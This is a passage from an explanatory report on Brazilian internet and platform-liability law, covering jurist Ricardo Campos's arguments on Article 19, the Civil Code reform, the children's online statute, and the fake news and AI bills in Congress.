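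If a social network user falsely accuses a doctor of a crime, the ruling changes little for the doctor. The accusation is an offence against honour, so the doctor still needs a court order before the platform becomes liable for leaving the post up. If Congress repealed Article 19, the doctor could presumably report the post and then rely on the platform's duties under the new book.

Campos called the original rule Brazil's "pet dinosaur". According to Senado Federal, he said he had asked for years, at public hearings in Congress, what ordinary citizen would go to court to remove a post. He said such people turn instead to another "social system", a term from Luhmann, by taking an antidepressant or looking for comfort in religion. People who cannot afford a lawsuit get little from a right they can use only by suing.

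He presented the bill as a middle way that adopts perhaps "3% to 5%" of what Europe has done. He thought technology companies might accept it, partly because it could prevent a harsher law that would actually censor speech. He also hoped it would ease the dispute between Congress and the Supreme Federal Court, which Portinho had accused of taking over the legislature's work.

However, requiring a court order also protects the person who wrote the post. If a platform risks liability as soon as someone complains, it has a reason to delete lawful criticism along with real defamation. The appeals and outside dispute bodies under the EU's Digital Services Act reduce this danger. A Civil Code cannot easily create such institutions, so the small part of the European model that Brazil copied might not include these safeguards. Souza also warned that repeal would contradict the new ruling and create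 legal uncertainty. Campos did not directly address that conflict.

The ruling partly resembles the hybrid regulation that Campos proposes in his thesis. The court told platforms to adopt self-regulation that includes a complaints system, due process and annual transparency reports.

### Three bills on platforms and AI

Campos's strongest claim to have shaped legislation concerns the ECA Digital, the statute on children and adolescents online that became law in September 2025. He told the senators that Senator Alessandro Vieira had asked him for a draft bill. Campos said he based the draft on international models and discussed it with international organisations, and that Vieira introduced it almost unchanged. This is his own account, but he gave it on the record in the Senate, where a false claim would have been easy to expose. Congress revised the text before passing it, so the draft is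 not evidence that he wrote any particular rule in the final statute.

Vieira also introduced Bill 2630/2020 on freedom, responsibility and transparency on the internet, widely called the "fake news bill". It passed the Senate in about three months, then slowed in the Chamber of Deputies. Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2023) records its rapporteur there, Orlando Silva, explaining the bill's three main parts to Congress's advisory council on the media. They would let users contest a platform's decision to remove their posts, require platforms to disclose more about how they operate, and change the rules on liability.

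The right to contest removals is close to Campos's emphasis on procedure, though he did not speak at that hearing. Silva expected a vote in the second half of 2023, but none took place. In April 2024 the Chamber's president, Arthur Lira, set the text aside and announced a new working group.

Bill 2338/2023, on the development and use of artificial intelligence, has gone further. Pacheco introduced it, the Senate approved it in December 2024, and a special committee of the Chamber took it up. The committee's twelfth meeting, on 10 September 2025, was about generative AI, copyright and the reliability of information (Câmara dos Deputados, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2025). Campos was not an invited speaker there either. The bill was still in the Chamber when he addressed the Senate five weeks later, and the deputies may have acted on it since.

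His connection with AI legislation is therefore mostly through the Civil Code draft, which has a chapter on AI. Porto told the senators that the chapter was consistent with Bill 2338 and also covered the use of AI to recreate the image of a living or dead person, which the bill left out. The chapter sets out who can authorise such a recreation and how others may profit from it. Campos did not discuss the AI bill in his own speech.

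### How the roles overlap

Campos has advised Congress in different capacities. He was a member of the Commission of Jurists and helped write its proposal. He was a guest at the October 2025 hearing and had no vote. He worked on the children's statute at one senator's request and mentioned no payment for that work. His paid advice, as far as his biographies show, is part of his private practice.

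Campos has helped write digital law while teaching it, advising clients on it and running an institute that sent proposals to a commission he sat on. Such combinations of roles are common in Brazilian law reform, and the Commission of Jurists also included judges and other practising lawyers. At the October hearing, the critics focused on the draft and did not object to Campos's other work.
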